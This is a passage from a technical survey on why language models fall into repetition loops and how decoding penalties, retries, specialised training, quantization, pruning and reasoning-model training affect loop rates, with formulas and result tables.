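The count penalty alone therefore seems better for reasoning and copying. DRY-C is better for long lists, because DRY's phrase penalty also pushes the model towards new items. On four of the five models, outputs with the count penalty alone contained 4.2 to 6.5 percentage points fewer of the requested items than outputs with DRY.

### Stopping and trying again

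Software can also leave the probabilities unchanged, stop an output when it starts to loop, and generate another. Because sampling is random, the next attempt may avoid the loop. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of looping, three attempts in a row would all loop 6.4% of the time. Real attempts at the same problem are probably not independent, so the benefit should be smaller.

Jha's version checks every 256 characters whether the reply ends in at least five copies of the same text. It allows up to three attempts per problem and also retries replies that reach the token limit. On 130 new coding problems, the damaged reasoning model solved 89 with the presence penalty alone and 104 with both the penalty and retries. The abandoned attempts use extra computation, and the rule can stop a good answer, though this seems rare. On saved replies, it would have stopped 72 of the 74 that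 ran to the limit and 2 of the 360 that ended in a correct solution.

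## Training models not to repeat

Penalties and retries leave the model's own probabilities unchanged, so the software has to apply these fixes to every output. Further training can change the probabilities. It may weaken the self-reinforcement that sustains loops, or it may only remove the loops that a particular test counts. Either could produce a low loop rate. The repeated-sentence experiment by Xu and colleagues is a better measure because it tests whether each copy of a sentence still makes another more likely.

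### Unlikelihood training

Welleck and colleagues add a second term to the usual training loss. The new term is small when the model gives unwanted tokens a low probability. If C is the set of unwanted tokens and α is the weight of the penalty, the loss at each step is

$$-\log p(x_t) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log(1 - p(c))$$

Unlikelihood training penalizes the model for predicting repeats, whereas repetition dropout hides repeated phrases during training. The penalty grows with the probability the model gives an unwanted token. When the penalty's weight, α, is 1, an unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 adds −ln 0.1, or 2.30, to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.11.

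The *token-level* form trains on real text and penalizes every earlier token except the correct next one. It therefore penalizes some reasonable words, and the model never trains on its own loops. The *sequence-level* form has the model continue a 50-token opening for 100 tokens with greedy decoding, then penalizes every token in a repeated phrase. Welleck and colleagues used the sequence-level form only in a final 1,500 updates, and about half of those updates still used the earlier loss. The table shows how much of the resulting text consisted of repeated four-word phrases.

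| Training | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.6 |
| Token-level | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.9 |
| Sequence-level | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.4 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | |

Given an opening about a song with lyrics in several languages, the standard model wrote "Portuguese" dozens of times. The model trained with both forms added "and German" and went on to describe the verses. Crowdworkers preferred its beam-search text to the standard model's 82% of the time. They preferred it to top-p samples from the standard model only 59% of the time, which was not a significant difference. A small group of language researchers preferred it to those samples 83% of the time.

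Other teams found larger drawbacks. Xu and colleagues report that text from a model trained with both forms was often barely related to the opening. In *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2022), applying the method to the smallest GPT-2 raised perplexity from 24.3 to 28.6. Raters scored the coherence of the model's top-p samples at 2.59 out of 5, compared with 2.92 after standard training.

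Unlikelihood training also fails the repeated-sentence test. The trained models started fewer loops, but the probability of another copy of the sentence still rose almost continuously with the number of copies.

### Training on artificial loops

DITTO, the method that Xu and colleagues proposed, targets self-reinforcement directly. They take a sentence from the training text, repeat it until it fills the context, and train the model to give each copy a lower probability than the last. For a token with probability pₙ in copy n, the loss is

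$$-\log\left(1 - \left|p_n - \lambda\, p_{n-1}\right|\right)$$

With λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest when a token's probability halves with each copy. If the token had a probability of 0.8 in the previous copy, a prediction of 0.4 gives a loss of zero, while a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Half of the updates use ordinary text, so the model can still learn to repeat names and set phrases where that helps.

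Xu and colleagues compared DITTO with their own version of unlikelihood training, using greedy decoding.

| Training | Repeated four-word phrases | Repeated sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.7 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, both forms | 7.6% | 0.05% | 26.0 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% | 24.3 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | | |

DITTO left more repetition than unlikelihood training, but its text was closer to human writing as measured by MAUVE, and human judges preferred it 65% of the time. Perplexity also improved, which suggests the model could still copy when useful.

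After this training, the probability of another copy in the repeated-sentence test fell quickly as copies accumulated. This is the most direct evidence that any of these methods weakens the underlying tendency to repeat. But the test closely resembles the training data, since both consist of one Wikipedia sentence repeated many times. The 22% of repeated phrases that remained shows that the training was only partly effective against shorter repeats. The models also weren't instruction-following models, so it is unclear whether a chatbot trained this way could still write a refrain on request.

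### Spreading out token representations

Su and colleagues argued that models loop because the vectors representing different tokens inside the network are too similar, which leads the model to produce the same tokens again. In the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, different tokens in a sentence had cosine similarities above 0.95.

Their training method, SimCTG, adds a loss for each pair of different tokens in a text. If the cosine similarity of the pair is s, the loss is

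$$\max(0,\ \rho - 1 + s)$$

With ρ set to 0.5, a pair with a similarity of 0.95 adds 0.45 to the loss, and a pair below 0.5 adds nothing. The training spread out the representations in the last layer and slightly improved perplexity, from 24.3 to 23.8. But under greedy decoding, the share of repeated four-token phrases barely changed, falling from 62.1% to 60.2%. If crowded representations were the main cause of loops, that share should have fallen much further.

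The large improvement came from combining SimCTG with a new decoding method, *contrastive search*. From the few most probable tokens, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\,p - \alpha\, s_{\max}$$

where s_max is the candidate's greatest similarity to any earlier token. With α = 0.6, a candidate with a probability of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.95 scores −0.37. A less probable but more distinctive candidate, with a probability of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.4, scores −0.20 and wins. If all candidates had a similarity of 0.95, the penalty would be the same for each and the most probable would win, as in greedy decoding. Contrastive search therefore needs representations that are well spread out. It reduced repeated phrases to 32.4% with the standard model and to 0.3%, the human level, with SimCTG.

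Most models may not need SimCTG training. Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, measured how crowded the representations were in 38 models across 16 languages and found crowding only in the small and medium English versions of GPT-2. Without SimCTG, contrastive search raised GPT-2 Large's diversity score from 5% under greedy decoding to 93%. The 5% score is also evidence against the original premise that crowding causes repetition, because GPT-2 Large repeats itself heavily even though its representations are not crowded.

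Researchers still disagree about crowding. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) argues that crowding arises from the attention mechanism itself, and compares representations across the layers of several kinds of model. The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement, since SimCTG changed the last layer but hardly affected the middle ones. According to *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024), the evidence on whether crowding harms a model's abilities is mixed.

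### Replacing one token at a time

Newer methods adjust the model's predictions only at the point where an unwanted phrase begins. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *Antislop* for overused phrases, not loops. Gemma-3-12B, for example, used the name "Elara" in stories about 85,000 times as often as people do. Their software monitors the model's output, backtracks whenever a banned phrase appears, and records which other tokens could have come at the point where the phrase began. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the chosen ones "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

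*Final token preference optimization*, or FTPO, then trains the model on that one position. For a rejected token r and a set of chosen tokens C, the main part of the loss is

$$\frac{\sum_{c \in C} w_c \ln\left(1 + e^{\,m - (z_c - z_r)}\right)}{\sum_{c \in C} w_c}$$

where z is a token's logit. The weight w falls to zero once a chosen token's logit leads by m, normally 2, which makes that token about seven times as probable as the rejected one. Other terms keep the rest of the vocabulary close to its original logits.

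Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. They used a language model to grade the writing.

| Training of Gemma-3-12B | Reduction in banned phrases | Writing quality | Word diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.8 | 100 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 101 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
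| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 91 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 95 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 74 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

FTPO did much less damage than DPO, though MMLU still fell three points with the shorter list. The limits on the training are essential. Without the cut-off at m, a similar run removed 98% of the banned phrases, but writing quality dropped to 19.6. Llama-3.3-70B was more fragile and tended to become repetitive, so the researchers trained only its output layer, which removed just 66% of the phrases.

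Even when Antislop removed most of the banned phrases, word diversity hardly rose.

### Training on the token that starts a loop

Paech later adapted FTPO to loops in a method called Antidoom, described in Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026). Liquid AI develops small language models. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers difficult mathematics and coding prompts at a low temperature.
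2. A detector finds passages that repeat at least four times and cover at least 60 characters.
3. The software marks the first token of the first repeat as rejected, and up to 20 plausible alternatives at that position as chosen.
4. FTPO trains the model on about 20,000 such examples.

The most common rejected tokens in an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B were " the", " So", "Alternatively" and "Wait". These words are often useful, so the software reduces their share of the examples to avoid suppressing them too strongly.

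Training with Antidoom cut the share of completions that looped from 10.2% to 1.4% in LFM2.5-2.6B and, under greedy decoding, from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B. Both models also scored higher on benchmarks. Liquid AI attributes the gain entirely to the reduction in looping, because the training taught no new mathematics or programming. After training, both models did best at low temperatures, which suggests that higher temperatures had helped mainly by preventing loops.

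Another team has since repeated the result on a much wider range of models. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six Arabic-specialized models, all trained with Antidoom's detector and the same FTPO settings. The table gives loop rates on held-out prompts, averaged over three temperatures from 0.1 to 0.6.

| Parameters | Before FTPO | After FTPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
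| 3.7 billion | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 billion | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

FTPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on Arabic benchmarks by about two points. Together with Liquid AI's results, this suggests that many outputs that would have looped now reach a correct answer.

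Antidoom probably leaves self-reinforcement largely intact, because it trains the model to avoid the first repeat rather than to escape a loop that already contains many copies. Liquid AI did not run the repeated-sentence test, which would check this. After one round of training, other tokens can begin to trigger loops, so Liquid AI sometimes runs a second round. Training for too long also tends to create new loops, so the company stops early, once the chosen tokens beat the rejected ones 35% of the time.

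The method may also act after a loop has already begun. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning models return to the same idea before they repeat the same words. A model trained to avoid verbatim repeats could still be stuck on the same idea, like the larger Gemma 4 models that Lazaridis and colleagues edited. Antidoom's better benchmark scores are evidence that this usually doesn't happen, but the loop detector would miss it when it does.

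As a practical standard, Jha proposes that such methods should beat stopping a loop and trying again. Liquid AI compares Antidoom only with the model before training. Even if retries solved as many problems, Antidoom would save the computation spent on abandoned attempts.

### Penalizing loops in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can reduce looping without a specific penalty for repetition. In *Jais 3*, a mathematics or coding answer receives no reward if it fails to finish within 16,384 tokens, which rules out a reward for endless loops. For other tasks, the reward also includes a repetition penalty. In instruction-following tasks, this penalty excludes text that the user asked the model to repeat.

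Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (2026) describes an earlier recipe that combined preference training with a repetition penalty. The company generated six answers to each prompt and used a looping answer as the rejected example whenever there was one. DPO on these examples cut the loop rate from 15.0% to 4.3%. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty on repeated n-grams early in training, then cut it to 0.4%. The figures don't separate the penalty's effect on the second drop from the effect of rewarding correct answers.

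Both kinds of training can also cause repetition. *ECHO* (2026) studied preference training that damages a model's vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, all the models from runs that averaged each response's per-token scores repeated themselves on at least 78% of prompts, compared with at most 37% for runs that summed them. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a length-dependent reward led a model to pad its reasoning on hard questions with repetition. An n-gram penalty shortened the reasoning and improved the model's results.

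*OmniVL-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting forged images and text, subtracts the text's rep-3 score from the reward. Such a penalty also lowers the reward for mathematical writing that reuses expressions. When *HAPO* (2025), a paper on training models to reason concisely, added a similar penalty, accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on GSM8K, 8 on MATH-500 and 9 on the harder problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest. The paper suggests that counting longer phrases and giving the penalty a smaller weight might work better.

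*NPG-Muse* (2025), which trains models on difficult graph problems, subtracts 1 from the reward only if a string of at least 20 characters appears five times in a row. The model can still reuse expressions normally. But a loop that changes one number in each copy would not be penalised, so training could favour varied loops over finished answers.

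## The effects of model size, instruction tuning, quantization and pruning

Developers make models larger to improve them, tune them to follow instructions, and compress them to save memory. Each of these changes can also affect how often a model loops. Released models usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to isolate any one effect by comparing them. The most useful experiments change one factor and keep the others fixed.

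### Size and amount of training

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models for more facts than exist. For example, one prompt introduced a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five, for the model to complete. The researchers used greedy decoding on 95 such questions and classed each item as correct, invented or repeated. To isolate the effect of size, they compared Pythia models, which share the same training data and procedure.

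Small Pythia models soon ran out of facts and repeated themselves. Larger ones gave more correct answers but also more made-up ones. On questions about nonexistent subjects, such as the manga of a fictitious artist, the share of made-up answers rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. More training had a similar effect. An early version of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia mostly repeated items, while later versions repeated less and made up more.

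Larger Pythia models repeated fewer list items and invented more, even when Ivgi and colleagues removed the number of items from the prompt. Repeated items fell from an average of 16.4 to 9.7 as the models grew, and invented ones rose from 2.9 to 6.2. When the prompt asks for 25 items, some such change is unavoidable, because fewer repeats must mean more correct answers, more inventions or an earlier stop. Sampling at a higher temperature also reduced repeats and increased inventions, and it produced fewer correct answers. A lower loop rate can therefore come with more invented answers, which are harder to notice than repeats.

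Li and colleagues, who proposed repetition dropout, found that repetition in OPT models fell sharply as model size increased to 6.7 billion parameters, then levelled off in larger models.

These are all older models, and the effect of size is less consistent in newer ones. Before they were trained against loops, larger Jais 3 models generally looped less, but the 36-billion-parameter model looped more than the 32-billion one. In the Gemma 4 tests by Lazaridis and colleagues, the smallest model looped least. Both teams were testing remedies and did not try to isolate the effect of size, so a controlled test on current models is still missing.

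### Instruction tuning

Li and colleagues also tuned one base model, Llama-2-7B, on three sets of instructions and responses, one of which they built from Wikipedia text.

| Tuning data | Rep-2 of the tuning data | Rep-2 of the generated text |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.8% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia | 10.3% | 54.1% |

Tuning on the Alpaca instruction dataset removed most of the repetition, but tuning on the Wikipedia set increased it, so the instruction format alone can't explain the improvement. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute the improvement to Alpaca's low repetition rate, but the datasets also differ in subject and style. Alpaca's answers are also mostly short, and a model that learns to stop sooner produces less text in which to repeat itself.

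In the tests by Ivgi and colleagues, instruction-tuned models generally repeated fewer facts than their base versions and invented more. Llama 3 70B was an exception, giving fewer facts of every kind after tuning because it often stopped early or changed the subject. When told to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all the tuned models invented more.

One result seems to conflict with these. Vera Zúñiga used the census that starts a model from two random tokens and checks whether it gets stuck repeating one token. In one matched pair, instruction tuning raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by 60.5 percentage points but left the model in the same broad class on the census. Adding a short prompt changed the census result much more. With no prompt, one model got stuck from 95% of starts, compared with 0.5% after a single start-of-text token, 100% after nine tokens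 of prose and 0% after nine tokens of chat formatting.

Both findings can be true because they come from testing the model under different conditions. Tuning mainly teaches a model how to respond to requests, and the unprompted census contains no request. The census also gives the model only two tokens at a time, so a repeated sentence can't reinforce itself. A tuned model may treat a two-token fragment much as its base version does and still loop far less when answering a question. The classes are also coarse, so tuning could have changed the number of stuck starts without changing the class.

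### How small changes in probability affect loops

Developers compress models mainly by *quantization*, which stores weights in fewer bits, or *pruning*, which removes some weights. Both slightly change the logits the network computes from the same context. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect on loops into the risk of entering a loop and the chance of staying in it.

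When a new word and one that would start a repeat are almost equally probable, a tiny shift in probability can determine whether greedy decoding enters a loop.

Once the text is in a loop, the chance of staying there for another token is

$$\rho = \frac{a}{a + e}$$

where a is the total probability of the tokens that continue the loop and e is the *escape mass*, the total probability of the tokens that leave it. Both count only tokens the sampler keeps. Suppose a is 0.85 and e is 0.05. The chance of staying is 94.4% per token, or about 6% over 50 tokens. If compression moves 0.04 from e to a, it rises to 98.9% per token and 57% over 50. A small error repeated at every step can thus make a long loop about ten times as likely.

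Lee and colleagues combine the two parts in an upper limit on the probability of a badly looping text:

$$P(\text{looping text}) \le R\,\bar{\rho}^{\,\ell}$$

R is the chance of entering a loop, ρ̄ is the highest chance of staying at any step, and ℓ is the number of consecutive steps needed for the text to count as looping. The formula helps explain why persistence matters so much, but it isn't a strict limit, because a text that leaves one loop can enter another.

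Compression errors can also favour the new word or increase the escape mass, so experiments are needed to determine whether compression causes more loops overall.

### Quantization

A common method of quantization replaces each weight w with a whole number and later converts it back to an approximate weight:

$$w_{\text{int}} = \text{clamp}\left(\text{round}(w/s) + z,\ 0,\ 2^N - 1\right), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,(w_{\text{int}} - z)$$

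N is the number of bits, s is the spacing between values, and z is the whole number that stands for zero. The clamp keeps the result in range. With two bits, s = 0.1 and z = 1, the only possible weights are −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so a weight of 0.034 becomes 0 and a weight of 0.27 becomes 0.2. Four bits allow 16 values and eight bits allow 256.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-bit models with quantized versions of the same models, using the same decoding settings. Quantizing to 8 bits, or quantizing only the weights to 4 bits, left accuracy and output length close to the 16-bit level. The table shows how more aggressive quantization affected a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. AWQ and GPTQ are two methods of choosing the rounded weights.

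| Version | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 85.6% | 5,200 |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,800 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache | 66.4% | 8,000 |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 47.0% | 23,400 |

The two 3-bit versions differ so much that the number of bits alone is a poor guide to how often a model loops. *Understanding the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Large Language Models* (2023) found 25–40% more duplicate words with an 8-bit method than with 4-bit ones, though duplicate words are only weak evidence of loops.

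Longer output isn't necessarily a sign of looping. Lotfi and colleagues found that the 3-bit AWQ model often reached the right answer and then abandoned it. This accounted for 139 of its 265 errors, compared with 19 of 72 at 16 bits. They also compared the two versions' next-token probabilities on identical text. The largest differences came where the 16-bit model's predictions were already uncertain, often at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Because next-token entropy is very low in an established loop, this suggests that quantization does more to start loops than to sustain them, but Lotfi and colleagues did not test that.

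At 4 bits, verbatim loops can be very rare. In *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 school mathematics problems and found no severe loops at 16 bits and one at 4 bits. They conclude that the main fault is failure to stop, since 49% of the wrong 4-bit answers ran out of tokens. But the limit was only 2,048 tokens, and the 16-bit model reached it 28 times, compared with 22 for the 4-bit model, so quantization doesn't seem to be the cause of the failure to stop here. In a follow-up with a 20,000-token limit, *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (2026), the 4-bit model reached the limit in 2 of 1,500 attempts at MATH-500 problems.

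In the first of these papers, Ettifouri and colleagues also explain why software cannot detect loops by adding each chosen token's log-probability to the entropy at that step and tracking the running total. Under ordinary sampling, this sum averages zero whether or not the text is good. In a confident loop, both terms are close to zero, so the total barely changes. The researchers therefore added a direct check for repeated phrases and made the software delete recent tokens and try again after an alarm. Accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, which was not statistically significant, and the method used 28% more tokens. A revised version in the follow-up paper gained 1.7 percentage points on MATH-500 and nothing on a harder test.

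Loops become a serious problem when models are quantized to 2 bits. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas et al., 2026) compared 16-bit and 2-bit versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, using the same prompts and decoding settings. At 2 bits, the 32B model looped mainly on harder tasks, while the 8B model looped on almost all tasks. Accuracy tended to fall more on tasks where the loop rate rose more, with a correlation of −0.85 between the two changes.

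Some loops began before the model had given an answer, and others began afterwards. In the second case, software can recover the answer. Alimaskina and colleagues used a *loop rescue* that either accepts the earlier answer or passes the problem to the 16-bit model. It raised the 2-bit 8B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%, but part of that gain came from the 16-bit model.

A short output limit can hide the damage from quantization. On a difficult science test, raising the limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens improved the accuracy of the 16-bit 32B model, but the 2-bit version's accuracy barely changed while its output grew much longer.

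Further training can remove most of this repetition. In *Right On Q*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained quantized models on their own answers to match the full-precision model's probabilities at each token. In a 2-bit Qwen3-1.7B, repeated tokens initially made up 6.7% of the first 4,000 tokens and 21.1% of the text beyond 8,000 tokens. After 100 training steps, the share was about 1% throughout. The quantized models still did worse than the originals after training. At 2 bits, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.7% on nine benchmarks, compared with 81.8% at full precision.

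### Pruning

*Width pruning* removes parts of each layer, such as attention heads, and *depth pruning* removes whole layers. Lee and colleagues had original and pruned Llama models continue 50-token openings from Wikipedia for 200 more tokens. They counted a text as looping if a repeated phrase dominated it.

| Model | Looping, greedy decoding | Looping, top-p at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.6% | 5.9% |
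| Width-pruned | 63.1% | 12.4% |
| Depth-pruned | 63.7% | 15.4% |

The pruned models were also trained further on Alpaca to repair them, so the results reflect both pruning and this training. If the training reduced repetition here as it did in Llama-2-7B, pruning alone does more harm than the table shows.

To study how loops begin, Lee and colleagues went back to the start of each loop in the original model's output, replaced two tokens with likely alternatives, and let the model continue. Looping fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling. The greedy result is better evidence that the replacement prevented loops, because greedy decoding would otherwise have produced the same text again. With sampling, a fresh attempt might have avoided the loop even without the replacement.

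They propose two training methods for pruned models. Both start from *distillation*, in which the pruned model learns to match the original's probabilities. FOCUS changes how much each token counts in this training. A token to which the original gives probability q has the weight

$$w = q^{\beta} + (1-q)^{\gamma}$$

If both exponents are 15, the weight is 0.86 for a probability of 0.99, 0.985 for 0.001 and almost zero for 0.5. The weighting therefore emphasizes matching the original model on its most and least likely tokens. This is meant to stop the pruned model from giving too much probability to words that are very unlikely under the original, which might otherwise lead it into a loop.

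RePAIR finds where the pruned model's output starts to loop and has the original model continue from just before that point. It then trains the pruned model to make this continuation more probable than the loop by a set margin. Antidoom also targets the start of a loop, but it changes the preference for a single token rather than training on a whole continuation.

The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after width pruning removed a quarter of it. The models wrote 100 tokens with top-p at 0.9.

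| Training | Looping | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 7.3% | 0.61 | 21.7 |
| Distillation and DITTO | 5.3% | 0.63 | 22.1 |
| Distillation and RePAIR | 2.2% | 0.68 | 22.1 |
| FOCUS | 1.7% | 0.64 | 22.3 |
| FOCUS and DITTO | 0.5% | 0.72 | 22.9 |
| FOCUS and RePAIR | 0.6% | 0.73 | 23.1 |

FOCUS accounted for most of the reduction in loops, and adding DITTO reduced them as much as adding RePAIR. Lee and colleagues also ran a version of the repeated-sentence test with ten copies of each sentence. The probability of continuing the loop rose more slowly after FOCUS than after ordinary distillation, and more slowly still with RePAIR added. The training therefore seems to make models less likely to stay in a loop as well as less likely to enter one.

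The improvement in overall quality is less clear. With a language model as judge, FOCUS and ordinary distillation each won 40.1% of their comparisons. FOCUS with RePAIR won 41.4% of its comparisons with FOCUS alone and lost 36.0%.

### Small models that rarely loop

A small model can have a very low loop rate if its developers train it for one task and measure how often it loops. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) built models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to transcribe scanned pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. After supervised training on transcriptions, they used DPO with looping outputs as the rejected examples. The DPO stage cut the loop rate by up to 87.6%, depending on the model.

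The final rates on their benchmark were 0.20% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.40% for the larger one. The gap could come from very few pages, so it isn't evidence that smaller models are better. Transcription is also easier than open-ended writing because the page determines what the model should write. Quantizing the models with AWQ cut the cost per page by up to 22%, with negligible loss of quality.

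Cardoso and colleagues recommend reporting the loop rate alongside accuracy because loops also affect other users of the same system. A looping request keeps using memory and processor time until it reaches the token limit, so the system can handle fewer requests at once. In their tests, a single loop could nearly double the processing time and cost of a whole set of requests.

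## Loops in reasoning models

Looping had become less common as instruction-tuned models improved, but it became more common again with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues found that Microsoft's instruction-tuned Phi-4 barely looped on contest mathematics, while the reasoning model built from it looped in 43% of its responses under greedy decoding.

A long chain of thought gives a model more chances to start a loop. It also includes many steps that lead back to an earlier point, such as restating the problem, rechecking a result, or dropping an approach and starting again. These steps are often useful, and models learn them from worked solutions, but a model that is too quick to use them can keep returning to the same place. Instruction-tuned models learn mostly from more direct answers, so they have less of this behaviour to overdo.

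### Size, distillation and difficulty

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. For each problem, they generated 20 responses at each of six temperatures, from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1. Most of the smaller models were *distilled*, which here means they were trained on chains of thought generated by another model, the teacher. The table shows how often some of the models looped at temperature 0.

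| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Within each distilled family, larger models looped less, and all the models looped less at higher temperatures. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) similarly found that larger models less often resumed from a point they had already rejected in failed attempts at AIME problems. Reinforcement learning seems to make little difference, though only one pair of models allows a comparison, Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which is the same model with a little reinforcement learning added.

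Harder problems also caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems, because they often found the answer and then kept repeating lines that announced it, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more than the teacher. The student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more than seven times as often as its teacher, QwQ-32B, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that *errors in learning* are a key cause of loops. The gap shows that some of the student's probabilities are wrong, but it doesn't explain why these errors lead to loops instead of ordinary wrong answers.

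### When the right step is hard to learn

Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and returns to an earlier point with probability 0.3. Greedy decoding from the teacher always moves forward. But the student can't tell the correct step from four others that are correct just as often in similar-looking contexts. Going back is easy to learn because it looks the same every time.

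If there are n steps that the student can't tell apart, and the teacher goes back with probability p, the student's average training loss is

$$-p \ln q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q_i$$

where q₀ is the student's probability of going back and the other q's are its probabilities for the n steps. The loss is lowest when q₀ = p and each of the others is (1 − p)/n. With five steps, the 0.7 splits into 0.14 each. Going back keeps its 0.3 and is now the most probable single choice, so greedy decoding goes back every time. Even three indistinguishable steps would be enough, since 0.7/3 is 0.23. Pipis and colleagues call this *risk aversion*. Divided probability had a similar effect in early chatbots, where it helped "I don't know" to beat every specific reply.

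With these numbers, the student goes back 30% of the time at temperature 1, 48% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.2, so lowering the temperature greatly strengthens a modest preference for going back.

To test this on a real network, Pipis and colleagues trained transformers with about 85 million parameters to find paths through small graphs. In each graph, a start point leads to a junction with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. The model reads a list of the connections and writes a walk. In the training walks, each move goes towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. Only the junction is difficult, because everywhere else there is one way forward. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan had already shown that transformers trained to predict the next token fail to learn which branch to take in graphs like these.

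Under greedy decoding, the model often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. When the branches were shorter, the model learned which one to take and the loops almost disappeared, which matches the finding that easier AIME problems cause fewer loops.

Pipis and colleagues have since corrected a padding error in the graph experiments and retrained the models. The correction changed some results but not the main conclusions, and it didn't affect the AIME tests.

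### Returning to the same mistake

A model can also loop when it keeps moving forward but repeats the same wrong choice. In another version of the graph task, the training walks choose a branch at random, follow it to the end, and return to the start if it is wrong. The correct probability for each branch is therefore 0.2, which is easy to learn approximately. The trained model was slightly off, giving some branches perhaps 0.25 and others 0.15.

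These small errors did harm mainly because they tended to repeat from one visit to the next. The model's top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, so greedy decoding kept sending it down the same branches. On average, it visited its most-used branch almost 12 times, and it reached the goal in only 44% of tests.

The model's second choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never picks the second choice, so the model's tendency to favour a branch it had just written would not explain this. Pipis and colleagues take this as evidence that the errors themselves persist over time, a pattern they call *temporally correlated errors*.

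The loops disappeared when the training walks were slightly less likely to revisit a branch. With a reduction of 0.1, greedy decoding never repeated a branch and always reached the goal. Developers could try a similar change by choosing teacher solutions that attempt a new approach after each failure, though nobody has shown that this works for full-sized reasoning models.

The two problems can also combine. In a graph with ten branches, the training walks chose the right branch half the time and divided the other half equally among four wrong ones, or 0.125 each. After trying a wrong branch, a model can identify that branch from its context but may be unable to distinguish the other nine. Its best prediction then gives the tried branch 0.125 and splits the remaining 0.875 equally among the nine, or about 0.097 each, which makes the branch that just failed the most probable choice. Greedy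 decoding reached the goal in 15% of tests, compared with 80% at temperature 1.

### How rare examples make a loop certain

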